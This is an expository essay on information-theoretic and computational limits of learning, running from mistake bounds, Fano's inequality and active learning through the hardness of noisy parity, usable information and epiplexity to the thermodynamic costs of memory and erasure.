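The expected number of mistakes is exactly five if every label splits the surviving rules evenly, because the learner then has a 50% chance of guessing each of ten labels correctly. It can be far lower. Suppose each of the 1,024 rules labels a different single input 1 and all others 0. The learner keeps predicting 0 and makes about one mistake, when the special input appears, but still gains 10 bits. Haussler and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the expected number of mistakes. For example, when a label carries 0.1 bits on average, the learner mispredicts it between 1.3% and 5% of the time.

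The argument extends to infinite lists of rules, because only the labels of the inputs that appear matter. For example, a rule might give a number the label 1 if it lies above some cut-off. There are infinitely many cut-offs, but they can label 1,023 distinct inputs in only 1,024 ways, so the expected number of mistakes on those inputs is again at most five. For n inputs the limit is ½ log₂(n+1). Haussler and colleagues generalise this with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For cut-offs, d is 1. When n is much larger than d, the expected number of mistakes is at most about (d/2) log₂(n/d), whatever the prior.

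### How many examples any learner needs

A learner can make few mistakes and still need many examples. The needle-hunter makes about one mistake but has to check about 512 inputs on average before it knows the rule. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the number of examples any learner needs.

Suppose there are M equally likely rules, and after seeing the sample the learner names one of them, with probability δ of being wrong. Imagine a colleague who knows the true rule and wants to correct the learner's guess. She first tells the learner whether the guess is right, which takes h(δ) bits on average. If it is wrong, she names one of the other M−1 rules, which takes log₂(M−1) bits. The learner's remaining uncertainty cannot exceed the average length of this message:

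H(θ|S) ≤ h(δ) + δ log₂(M−1).

The learner started with log₂ M bits of uncertainty, so the sample must have carried at least

log₂ M − h(δ) − δ log₂(M−1) bits.

With 1,024 rules and a 10% chance of failure, the learner must gain at least 10 − 0.469 − 1.000 = 8.531 bits. If noise flips each label with probability 0.1, someone who knows the rule is still uncertain about each label by h(0.1) = 0.469 bits. A label has at most 1 bit of entropy, so an example carries at most 0.531 bits about the rule, which is the capacity of Shannon's binary symmetric channel at this noise level. Dividing 8.531 by 0.531 gives 16.07, so the learner needs at least 17 examples. A common simplification replaces h(δ) by 1 and M−1 by M, and gives a slightly weaker bound of about 15.

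Seventeen examples may not be enough. Without noise, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of nine, but nine labels have only 512 possible patterns, so the learner would name the right rule at most half the time and needs a tenth example. With 10% noise, suppose any two rules disagree on a random half of the inputs. The chance that a particular wrong rule fits n examples at least as well as the true one is then at most 0.8ⁿ. For 42 examples and 1,023 wrong rules, these chances add up to less than 0.09. Learning such a rule therefore takes between 17 and 42 examples.

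A learner needs far more examples when the candidate rules rarely disagree. If each rule labels just one of 1,024 inputs positive, and the learner sees random inputs with noiseless labels, the first label gives an average of h(1/1,024) = 0.011 bits. Haussler and colleagues prove that with random inputs the expected information per label never rises as examples accumulate, so by Fano's inequality the learner needs at least 764 examples. It actually needs about 2,350, because random inputs often repeat.

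### Choosing the examples

If the learner can choose which input to have labelled, instead of taking whatever comes, and the labels are free of noise, the most informative choice is the input on which the surviving rules split most evenly. When the rule is a cut-off, this gives binary search. Suppose the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner asks for the label of 1/2, then repeatedly asks for the label of the midpoint of the interval that remains. Each label gives exactly 1 bit, and ten labels confine the cut-off to an interval of length 1/1,024.

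Here is the expected information about the cut-off, in bits, under three ways of choosing the inputs:

| Examples | Random inputs | Evenly spaced inputs, fixed in advance | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 3.46 | 10 |
| 100 | 6.06 | 6.66 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.36 | 9.97 | 1,000 |

A random input is informative only if it falls inside the interval where the cut-off may still lie, and after n examples the average length of that interval is 2/(n+2). The total information gained from n examples is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n+1) nats, which grows by about one bit each time n doubles, twice the rate for the coin. Shrinking the interval to an average length of 1/1,024 takes 2,046 random examples.

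Even spacing is the best plan fixed in advance, and it gains only about 0.6 bits over random inputs. Nearly all of binary search's advantage comes from using each answer to choose the next question. Chernowitz gives a smaller example, with four rules and four inputs, in which two questions always identify the rule if the second depends on the first answer. No pair fixed in advance can do this, and the best pair leaves an average of half a bit of uncertainty about the rule.

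Binary search needs fewer labels than random inputs but leads to more mistakes. A learner that predicts each label before seeing it is wrong half the time during the search, so it makes an average of five mistakes in ten examples. With random inputs, it makes an average of only 3.6 mistakes in 2,046 examples, because it can already work out most of the labels.

In *Active Learning for Function Approximation*, Sung and Niyogi (1994) derived procedures for choosing data for polynomials and for step functions, which are cut-offs of this kind. They found that the learner needed fewer examples with these procedures. But choosing the questions does not help in the needle problem, where each question can single out at most one input and the learner needs about 512 questions on average in any order. Asking the most informative question at each step does not always give the best sequence, and Chernowitz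 notes that finding the best sequence is NP-complete in general, which means that no fast method is known.

With noisy labels, the learner should ask about the input whose label has the most mutual information with the rule, which is Lindley's measure applied to a single question. The most uncertain label may not be the most informative, because a label decided by a fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy but gives no information about the rule.

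MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, showed that the best choice also depends on what the learner wants information about, and derived a different criterion for each of three goals. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, explain why this matters. Suppose one cut-off governs 99% of the inputs the learner will meet and an unrelated cut-off governs the other 1%. A learner who maximises information about the whole rule values a bit about either cut-off equally, although bits about the second barely improve its predictions. Bickford Smith and colleagues instead choose the input whose label is expected to tell the learner most about the labels it will have to predict, and this gave better predictions. Chernowitz points out that, if all inputs matter equally, this expected information is proportional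 to the numerator of leverage.

All three of MacKay's criteria assume that the true rule is among the candidates, which he suspected was their main weakness. Suppose a learner uses binary search to find a single cut-off, but the true rule gives the label 1 only to numbers between 0.6 and 0.8. The learner asks about 0.5 and gets 0, then asks about 0.75 and gets 1. After that, it closes in on 0.6 and never asks about anything above 0.75. It ends up almost certain of a rule that is wrong for a fifth of all inputs, and no label it has seen contradicts that rule. With random inputs, it would soon have seen one that did.

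### What one label is worth

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a single binary label can give a learner many bits of information about the rule. They use this to explain how a few examples can bring out a skill that a language model already has. In their illustration, a learner has m equally likely hypotheses and sees an example that fits only one of them. The learner's uncertainty drops from log₂ m bits to zero. They conclude that the mutual information between label and hypothesis can be as large as log₂ m, even when the label's own entropy is small.

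This conclusion is wrong. The mutual information equals the label's entropy minus the entropy that remains once the rule is known, so it cannot exceed the label's entropy, which is at most 1 bit. Haussler and colleagues also state that a labelled example yields at most 1 bit on average.

The average matters here because a single label can carry more, though the more information a label carries, the less often it occurs. In the needle problem, a label of 1 identifies one rule among 1,024 and so carries 10 bits, but it occurs on the first question only once in 1,024 times. Otherwise the label is 0, which eliminates one rule and carries 0.0014 bits. Weighted by how often each label occurs, the average is the 0.011 bits calculated earlier.

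Donoway and colleagues also state a formal proposition, which requires that exactly one hypothesis fits the example and that the hypotheses divide evenly among the possible labels. Both conditions can hold only if there are equal numbers of labels and hypotheses, so a binary label allows only two hypotheses, and one bit identifies the correct one. The proposition also limits a label's contribution to excess description length, their measure of what a model absorbs in training, to the logarithm of the number of possible labels. For a binary label, this gives the same limit of 1 bit. A label with more possible values, such as a whole sentence, can carry more than 1 bit on average.

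Donoway and colleagues' observation about elicitation still holds if the gain is summed over unseen inputs. Suppose a learner has only two equally likely candidates, Always 0 and Always 1, and 1,024 inputs to predict. One label gives 1 bit about the rule and removes 1,024 bits of predictive uncertainty, 1 bit for each input, which is the largest possible ratio. A language model that already has a skill may be in a similar position. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" could each be the right kind of answer. If the three kinds are equally likely, finding out which one is wanted takes only 1.58 bits, however many questions it applies to, because the model learned the rest in earlier training.

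## A hidden parity rule: enough information, too little computation

A parity rule picks a subset of the d input bits and labels an input 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. There is one rule for every subset, so if all 2^d rules are equally likely, the learner starts with d bits of uncertainty about the source. With only 100 input bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ rules, too many for crossing them off a list to be practical.

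### Solving a parity by linear algebra

Write the subset as a string s of d bits, with sᵢ = 1 if input bit i belongs to it. The label of an input x is then s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s_d x_d, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so each example is a linear equation in the unknown bits of s. Here are four examples of a rule on four bits:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 |
| 0110 | 1 |
| 1011 | 0 |
| 0101 | 0 |

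Adding the first three inputs position by position gives 0001, and their labels add up to 0, so s₄ = 0. Adding the fourth example to this result gives the input 0100 with label 0, so s₂ = 0. The first example then gives s₁ = 1 and the second gives s₃ = 1. The label is the parity of bits 1 and 3.

This procedure, Gaussian elimination, takes roughly d³ steps, about a million for 100 input bits. It never looks at the list of 2¹⁰⁰ rules.

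Four examples were enough here because no input was a sum of the others. If an input is a sum of earlier ones, the learner can already work out its label, so the label carries no information. The label of any other input rules out exactly half of the surviving rules and carries 1 bit. Almost all random inputs are informative until the learner has nearly finished, so it needs only d + 1.6 examples on average. After d + 10 examples, the chance that the learner still hasn't determined the subset is below 0.1%.

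### Noisy labels

Now suppose noise flips each label with probability 0.1. Each example then carries at most 0.531 bits, as in the previous section, so by Fano's bound the learner needs about d/0.531, or 1.9d, examples. For large d, a learner with unlimited time needs only slightly more than that if it tests every subset and keeps the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. For 100 input bits, the noise raises the requirement from about 102 examples to about 190.

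The computation suffers much more. Gaussian elimination adds labels together, and a sum of t labels is correct only if noise flipped an even number of them. With a noise rate of η this has probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)^t.

To isolate one bit of s when d is 100, elimination adds about 50 labels, and the sum is correct with probability 0.500007.

One way around this is to draw 100 examples from a large pool, solve for the rule as if all their labels were correct, check the answer on other examples and start again if it fails. All 100 labels are correct about once in 38,000 draws, which an ordinary computer can manage. With 1,000 input bits, each draw needs 1,000 examples, and all their labels are correct only about once in 10⁴⁶ draws.

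The fastest known method for large d, which Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003, looks for sums of only a few examples. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026) explain it step by step in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*. The learner divides the d positions into ½ log₂ d blocks and sorts the examples into buckets whose inputs agree on the last block. It picks one example from each bucket and adds it to the others in that bucket, which turns their last block into zeros. It repeats this one block at a time until only one block remains and it can find sums that isolate a single bit of s.

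Each round at most doubles the number of original labels in a sum, so the final sums contain at most √d labels instead of about d/2. With 1,024 input bits there are five blocks of about 205 positions, and each sum has at most 32 labels. Such a sum is correct 50.04% of the time, and a majority vote over tens of millions of them is enough to determine the bit. But the learner needs something like 2²⁰⁵ examples to fill the buckets. At this size and noise rate, guessing clean examples still takes less computation, although its running time grows exponentially in d and the bucket method's grows exponentially only in d/log d.

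Lyubashevsky (2005) reduced the number of examples to d^(1+γ), for a small constant γ, by summing random groups of the original examples to make new ones, but the running time rises to an exponential in d/log log d. So a modest number of examples can contain more than enough information to identify the rule, yet no known method finds it in a reasonable time.

### The status of the problem in 2026

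Nobody has proved that noisy parity is hard, but cryptographers assume it is and build encryption and authentication schemes on that assumption. According to *Beyond LWE* (2026), an analysis of cryptographic assumptions, the known proofs that connect random instances to worst-case problems apply only at extreme noise rates, not at the rates that public-key encryption uses.

As of late September 2026, Kothari and colleagues still described the two algorithms above as the state of the art after more than 20 years. AI systems found new attacks in cryptography that year, but on other targets. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher.

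Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that in October OpenAI announced a proof, generated by its models, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time exponential in its number of variables. Disproving it does not by itself speed up noisy parity, because rewriting a noisy parity problem as 3-SAT in the usual way takes about d² variables or more, and a time somewhat below exponential in d² can still be far longer than testing all 2^d subsets.

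*A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) makes a small advance on a sparse version of the problem, in which every input has exactly k ones and the task is to tell the rule's noisy labels from random ones. In principle, 2d examples suffice for inputs of d bits. The efficient methods all look for a small set of inputs that add up to zero, because the rule then contributes nothing to the sum of their labels, leaving only noise. If the noise is rare, the sum is usually 0, whereas random labels sum to 0 half the time. With k = 3, 10,000 input bits and one label in 1,000 flipped, the earlier methods need on the order of a million examples and Bangachev's needs about 100,000, ignoring constant factors. Bangachev's method extends a 2009 algorithm by Alon and Feige, a connection he discovered using AI.

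A gap of this kind can also arise without noise. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, studies rules that can be any function of a few of their N input bits. Suppose 20 of about a million input bits matter. Identifying such a rule takes at most about a million bits of information, nearly all of it for the table of 2²⁰ outputs. The obvious method tries all of the roughly 10¹⁰² sets of 20 positions. Vardi proves that no method can be much faster as N grows, if a problem called learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. That problem resembles noisy parity but uses arithmetic with a larger modulus. The result holds even if the learner may output any accurate predictor.

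Vardi's learner must cope with every distribution of inputs. *Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) shows that limits on the source of the inputs can matter as much as limits on the learner. It constructs a class of rules that requires exponentially many examples to learn in general, but only polynomially many if an efficient program generates the inputs. The labels vary only on inputs that efficient programs can hardly reach, except for a few stored in the program, so the learner can memorise the examples it sees.

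### Learning from averages

Kearns introduced statistical queries in 1993 as a model of learners that tolerate noise. The learner requests a statistic, such as how often bit 3 and the label are both 1, and receives its value over the whole distribution to within a tolerance τ, without seeing any individual examples. Noise that flips each label with probability η shrinks every correlation with the label by the same factor, 1 − 2η, so the learner can correct for it.

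This kind of learner cannot learn parities efficiently, as Blum, Furst and colleagues proved in 1994. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their labels are uncorrelated. A query about the label measures its correlation with some function g whose values lie between −1 and 1. The squared correlations of g with all 2^d parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of the parities can have a correlation with g above the tolerance τ. Zero is an acceptable answer for all the others, so that answer eliminates at most 1/τ² rules. With 100 input bits and a tolerance of 0.001, each query eliminates at most a million of about 10³⁰ rules, so the learner needs about 10²⁴ queries.

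Neural networks learn from similar averages. When a network trains on squared error, the gradient for each weight depends on the rule only through the average of the label times the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. This is again a correlation between the label and a function fixed without knowledge of the rule. Its typical size across all rules is at most 2^(−d/2) times the size of the derivative. For 100 input bits that factor is about 10⁻¹⁵, which is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and the sampling noise of any feasible batch.

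Gaussian elimination and the bucket method escape the bound because they add particular examples to each other instead of averaging over them. The bound therefore rules out learning by averaging but does not settle how hard the problem itself is. In another case, Kothari and colleagues adapt the bucket method to certify that a system of equations has no good solution. Their algorithm is faster than the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful family of optimisation methods that would need exponential time for this task. Bangachev likewise notes that simple algorithms solve some cases of sparse noisy parity that two standard heuristics predict to be hard.

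A parity of only k bits is easier for gradient training, because there are fewer rules to tell apart. With 30 input bits and k = 3 there are 4,060 subsets, and the average signal may be as large as 1/64 of the derivative. Barak, Edelman and colleagues tested this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) by training various neural networks on small sparse parities with stochastic gradient descent. The networks succeeded after about d^O(k) steps, close to the statistical-query limit, although nothing in their design favoured sparse rules. The loss stayed flat for most of the run and then fell abruptly. The paper's analysis points to steady progress during the flat stretch, rather than a random search for the subset. The relevant bits receive slightly larger gradients than the others, and training amplifies this difference long before it affects the loss. A similar process may explain why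 some networks generalise only long after they have fitted their training data.

In 2024, Kou, Chen and colleagues proved that a variant of gradient descent learns k-bit parities with about d^(k−1) examples. That number is polynomial in d for a fixed k, but it is about 10⁸ for k = 5 and d = 100, even though a few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the parity.

### Showing the steps

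The difficulty can vanish if the learner sees the steps used to compute the label. Suppose each example also lists the running parity, that is, the parity of the subset's bits among the first position, the first two positions, and so on. Wherever an input bit is 1, the running parity changes at that position if and only if the bit belongs to the subset. One example therefore reveals about half the bits of s. For 100 input bits, the learner needs about 8 examples on average instead of 102, since each example shows 100 outputs instead of one.

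Noise does little harm in this setting. If each running parity is flipped with probability 0.1, each comparison of neighbouring parities is wrong 18% of the time, and a majority vote for each position still recovers the whole subset from 60 examples more than 90% of the time. If the learner saw only the final label, with the same noise, it would need about 190 examples even with unlimited computing time, and drawing a clean set of examples by chance from a larger pool would take about 38,000 attempts.

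Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, analyse a more general version, inspired by language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. Their source generates T bits one at a time, and the last is the answer. Each new bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the previous d bits is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. On the order of d² examples that show only the final answer contain enough information to learn the rule, but learning from them is computationally hard under cryptographic assumptions. If the examples also show all the intermediate bits, learning takes polynomial time. Unlike in the running-parity example, the intermediate bits mainly reduce computation, since the number of examples needed was already modest without them.

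That gain depends on where the steps come from. Joshi and colleagues consider two generators that reach the same correct answers by different steps, each supplying the worked examples for its own part of the inputs. They prove that learning can be hard again, even when the learner knows which generator produced each example. The learner can imitate each generator on that generator's own inputs, but it may not be able to tell which imitation to use on a new input, because the boundary between the two parts can be hard to learn. This difficulty disappears if the learner may give two answers and succeeds when either is right.

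Joshi and colleagues also show that a small set of steps from one generator can be enough where a large unlabelled mixture from several is useless. They compare this to selecting and reformatting training data for language models. The hardness results apply to learners that do not choose their examples. If the learner can choose which source to ask about which inputs, an efficient method exists, and the number of worked examples it needs from each source does not depend on how accurate the final predictor must be.

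### Information that a bounded learner can use

None of this changes the mutual information. If the subset is fixed, a noiseless parity label shares 1 bit with its input, whether or not anyone can compute it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) starts from a similar case, in which encrypted military messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are of no use to someone who cannot decrypt them.

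Their alternative begins with a set V of allowed predictors. The V-entropy of the label Y given the input X, H_V(Y|X), is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V achieves. H_V(Y) is the lowest loss when the predictor does not receive the input. V-information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals mutual information. Otherwise it can be lower, and the information that X gives about Y need not equal the information that Y gives about X.

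Suppose the label is again the parity of bits 1 and 3, and V is logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the input bits. Neither bit alone correlates with the label, and the best weights are all zero, so the V-information is 0 bits. Adding the parity of bits 1 and 3 as an input feature raises the V-information to 1 bit, although this feature is a function of the existing ones. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting a text has the same effect.

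Computing a new feature from the data can help when V excludes some predictors, because the remaining ones may be unable to compute that feature themselves. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality. Under that inequality, processing cannot add information for the best conceivable predictor, which could have computed the feature anyway.

The drawback is that the number of bits now depends on V as well as the data. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), what a learner can use depends on the predictor's built-in assumptions and expressiveness as well as on the representation. If V includes products of two input bits, the inputs in the parity example above carry 1 bit of V-information about the label before any processing. V-information is also calculated using the best predictor in V, whether or not training could find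 it. If V contains all the parity rules, the inputs carry 0.531 bits of V-information about labels with 10% noise for any number of input bits, including sizes at which no known algorithm finds the rule.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit computing time instead of fixing a family of predictors. Consider all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X and run within a time limit T. Choose the one that minimises

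|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)],

the length of the program in bits plus the expected code length of the data under its predictions. Finzi and colleagues call the length of this best program the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining code length their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity thus counts the structure that a limited observer can put into a model, and time-bounded entropy counts what looks random to that observer.

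A pseudorandom generator shows how time-bounded entropy differs from Shannon entropy. Suppose a deterministic program stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. The Shannon entropy of those bits is 256 bits. Their time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, because a fast program can do no better than treat them as coin flips. Their epiplexity is close to zero. The proof assumes that such generators exist, as nearly all of modern cryptography does.

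Computation can also create structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of running a cellular automaton for 48 steps. The automaton is a row of 64 cells that update by a simple fixed rule. Under rule 15 the models learned the task quickly, and the data had little time-bounded entropy or epiplexity. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the data had high time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly with more computation, and the data had high epiplexity. The three programs that generated the data are almost the same length.

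Epiplexity depends on the time limit as much as V-information depends on the family V. Finzi and colleagues formatted chess games with the final board either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first gave higher epiplexity, probably because the model then has to work out how the position arose, but the difference vanished at small computing budgets. They also used two estimation methods. The simpler one takes the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, much as excess description length does. The stricter one constructs an explicit code for the trained network, and its estimates are typically several times smaller.

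For noisy parity, the formal definition of epiplexity gives a different value from an estimate based on a real training run. If the subset is fixed and the sample is large enough, the best program simply contains the subset, so the labels have an epiplexity of about d bits even though nobody knows how to find that program quickly. The training estimate would be near zero, because the loss would never fall. Finzi and colleagues mention that the programs could be restricted to models that a given training procedure can reach, which would close this gap and tie the measure even more closely to one kind of learner.

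### From a compressor to a learner

A model that predicts data well also gives them a short code. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, examine how far we can reverse this and treat any good compressor as a learner.

The first step is to show that a near-optimal compressor defines a near-perfect model of the source. Let c(x) be the number of bits to which the compressor reduces a message x, and give x a probability proportional to 2^(−c(x)). If no compressed message is the beginning of another, and the average compressed length exceeds the entropy of the source by at most ε bits, then the relative entropy of the true distribution with respect to this one is also at most ε bits.

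Using the model is harder. The obvious way to turn the weights into probabilities, or to draw a message from them, is to run the compressor on every possible message, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 bits. Goldberg and colleagues call this sampling problem one of the central obstacles to deriving efficient learners from assumptions about compression.

The problem goes away when there are few possible outputs. To predict the next bit of a text, the learner compresses the text once with a 0 appended and once with a 1. If the results are 812 and 815 bits long, the 0 gets 2³ = 8 times the weight of the 1, so its probability is 8/9. The learner can then generate a long message one short block at a time, as a language model does.

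The guarantee allows an error of about log₂ n bits per block for a message of n bits, or about 10 bits at n = 1,000. Keeping the error to half the block length requires 20-bit blocks, with about a million candidates each. Keeping it to a tenth requires 100-bit blocks, with about 10³⁰ candidates each. The method is therefore efficient only for a fixed, moderate accuracy.

At that accuracy, Goldberg and colleagues report an exact condition, which Hirahara and Nanashima proved. A fast program can generate a source's output sequentially if and only if the output compresses well block by block, with each block described by a short, fast program that may use the earlier blocks. Good compression of the whole message is not enough. Given the inputs, a thousand noisy parity labels on 100 input bits, with 10% noise, take about 569 bits to describe, including 100 bits to record the subset. If noisy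 parity is as hard as it seems, then for large d a short block of further labels takes nearly one bit per label, because a shorter description would have to include the subset or a fast way of finding it.

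## A physical memory: the heat cost of learning

A learner has to keep its state in something physical, such as a brain, a notebook or a computer chip. In physics, an object's entropy measures how many arrangements its atoms could have, given its temperature, volume and other large-scale properties. For W equally likely arrangements it is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so one bit of uncertainty about the arrangement corresponds to k ln 2 of physical entropy. Shannon noticed that his formula for entropy has the same form as the one in physics. Physicists have argued since 1929 about whether the entropy a learner removes is the same entropy that limits heat engines.

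### Szilard's engine

In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that watches gas molecules and opens a small door to let fast ones through one way and slow ones the other. One side of the container warms and the other cools without any work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule in 1929. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* describes his engine's cycle:

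1. A molecule bounces around in a box of volume V, in contact with surroundings at temperature T.
2. An operator slides a partition into the middle, which traps the molecule on one side.
3. The operator finds out which side and records it, gaining one bit.
4. The operator connects the partition to a weight. The molecule pushes the partition to the far end and lifts the weight, while heat from the surroundings replaces the energy it loses.
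5. The operator removes the partition, and the box is back in its original condition.

The pressure of one molecule in a volume v is kT/v, so the work the molecule does as v grows from V/2 to V is kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The engine seems to have used one bit of information to turn heat entirely into work.

A less reliable record yields less work. Suppose it is wrong 10% of the time, so that it shares 0.531 bits with the molecule's position. The operator does best to stop the partition when the recorded side fills 90% of the box. The operator then gains kT ln 1.8 of work when the record is right and loses kT ln 5 when it is wrong, for an average gain of 0.531 kT ln 2. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) derives the general rule that a measurement raises the work available from a system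 by at most kT ln 2 for each bit of mutual information between the system and the record. It also describes an experiment that replaced the molecule with an electron on one of two metal islands and extracted kT ln 2 of work per bit, with a fidelity of 75%.

### Landauer's limit and Bennett's argument

The second law survives only if some other part of the cycle produces enough entropy to compensate. Szilard mostly attributed this entropy to the measurement. Léon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor later agreed, reasoning that the operator needs light to see the molecule. In 1961 Rolf Landauer identified a different source of entropy, the resetting of a memory.

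Szilard's box can serve as a memory, with the molecule on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. To reset it to 0 without knowing what it holds, the operator removes the partition, reinserts it at the far right and pushes it back to the middle. This takes kT ln 2 of work, all of which becomes heat. Landauer argued that no device can reset a bit with less heat. A reset takes two possible starting states to one final state, but under the laws of mechanics two different states never become one, so the difference between them has to pass into the surroundings. This minimum of kT ln 2 per bit is called Landauer's limit. At room temperature, one joule is enough to reset 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at this limit.

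Destroying information without resetting the memory requires no work. If the operator takes the partition out, waits and puts it back, the old bit is gone, but the memory now holds a random value.

Charles Bennett argued that measurement can also be done without dissipating energy. Bennett (2011) explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that copying a value into a blank register is reversible, because subtracting the original from the copy makes the register blank again. But Szilard's operator starts the cycle with a blank memory and ends it with "left" or "right", at random. Clearing the memory takes kT ln 2 of work, exactly what the engine gained.

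The philosophers John Earman and John Norton tried to avoid the clearing step. Their engine runs one of two programs, depending on which side the molecule is on. The "right" program ends by switching its memory to "left", which need not release heat because the memory always holds "right" at that point. Both programs then return to the start. Bennett replied that this return to a common starting point itself merges two states into one, so the heat is released there.

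For a learner, this means the heat comes from forgetting. If the learner that watched 100 coin flips keeps only the number of heads and clears the record, it erases 68.22 bits about the order of the flips and must release at least 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) applies Landauer's limit to fitting a line through the origin and likewise finds that the number of data points accounts for most of the heat, and that fitting noisier data releases more. Bennett showed that any deterministic computation can run in reversible steps if it keeps a copy of its input, so in principle a learner with unlimited blank memory need not release any heat.

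### Norton's objections

Laboratory evidence supports Landauer's limit under the conditions he assumed. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes experiments in which a laser holds a tiny bead in one of two positions and the work needed for a complete erasure reaches the limit. If the two positions have different volumes, the average work can be less than kT ln 2.

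Norton (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, disputes the theory that Landauer and Bennett built around the limit. He mainly objects that they neglect thermal fluctuations, the random jostling that can undo any step on a molecular scale. To have odds of W₂ to W₁ of ending in its final state rather than its initial one, a step must create k ln(W₂/W₁) of entropy. At odds of 999 to 1 that is 6.9k, about ten times the limit for resetting a bit. Measuring and copying are steps too, so on this account they also create entropy. The heat then depends on how many steps a learner takes and how reliable they must be, and forgetting has no special role.

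Bennett argues that the heat per step can approach zero if the steps are slow enough. He describes a computer that wanders through its calculation by random thermal motion, with only a weak push forward. Norton answers that this wandering, like a gas expanding freely into a larger space, creates entropy even though it releases no heat. I found no experiment in this literature that settles the question for a whole computation.

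Norton also objects to treating uncertainty about a memory as physical entropy. A gas molecule moves between its possible states, but a memory must stay in one state to be of any use. For a memory whose two states have equal volume, his analysis gives a cost of k ln 2 for a reset even if the bit was 90% likely to be 0 and so had only 0.469 bits of entropy. In general his cost is

−k [p₀ ln q₀ + p₁ ln q₁],

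where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the two states and q₀ and q₁ are their shares of the physical volume. This has the same form as a code length under a wrong model, and it exceeds the entropy by the relative entropy of p from q. Norton's cost is therefore never below Landauer's, so the limit still holds as a minimum for this kind of reset, but the entropy of the data does not give the actual cost. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025), Norton adds that the minimum applies only if the reset leaves the surroundings in the same state whatever the memory held.

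### Memory that does not predict

Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, connect heat with the quality of what a system remembers. Their system sits in a heat bath and responds to a signal that changes at random. At each step the signal takes a new value, which does work on the system, and the system then adjusts. Let xₜ be the signal at step t and sₜ the system's state after it adjusts. With information in bits, the average work dissipated when the signal next changes is

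kT ln 2 × [I(sₜ;xₜ) − I(sₜ;xₜ₊₁)].

The first term is the system's memory of the current signal, and the second is how much information that memory carries about the next one. Still and colleagues call the difference nostalgia. Szilard's engine helps explain the formula, since correlation with the current signal could in principle yield kT ln 2 of work per bit. Once the signal changes, only the part that also correlates with the new value remains usable.

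For example, suppose the signal is up or down and keeps its value 90% of the time. A state that copies it almost perfectly holds about 1 bit about the current value and 0.531 bits about the next, so each change wastes about 0.469 kT ln 2. If the signal is instead a series of flips of a coin of unknown bias, a copy of the first flip holds 1 bit about that flip but only 0.08 bits about the second, so nearly the whole bit is wasted.

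Total nostalgia over all the steps sets a minimum on the total dissipated work, and the system usually dissipates more than this because it also loses energy while it adjusts. Nostalgia also adds to Landauer's limit, so the heat released must cover both the information erased and the nostalgia. The result applies far from equilibrium, but it assumes that the system does not influence the signal, and it counts only memory of the signal's current value, not of earlier ones. It also does not show that an efficient system must learn. A system with no memory has no nostalgia, so only systems with memory must predict to be efficient.

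### A neuron that learns labels

Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, analyse a single neuron with explicit weights. It receives P patterns of N inputs, each +1 or −1. A fair coin toss fixes each pattern's true label in advance. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and divides by √N to get an activation A. It predicts +1 rather than −1 with odds of exp(A/kT), so heat makes its predictions noisy. Three forces move each weight: a spring that pulls it towards zero, thermal noise, and a learning force that depends on the patterns and labels.

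Their main result is

Σ I(true label; predicted label) ≤ Σ [ΔS + ΔQ].

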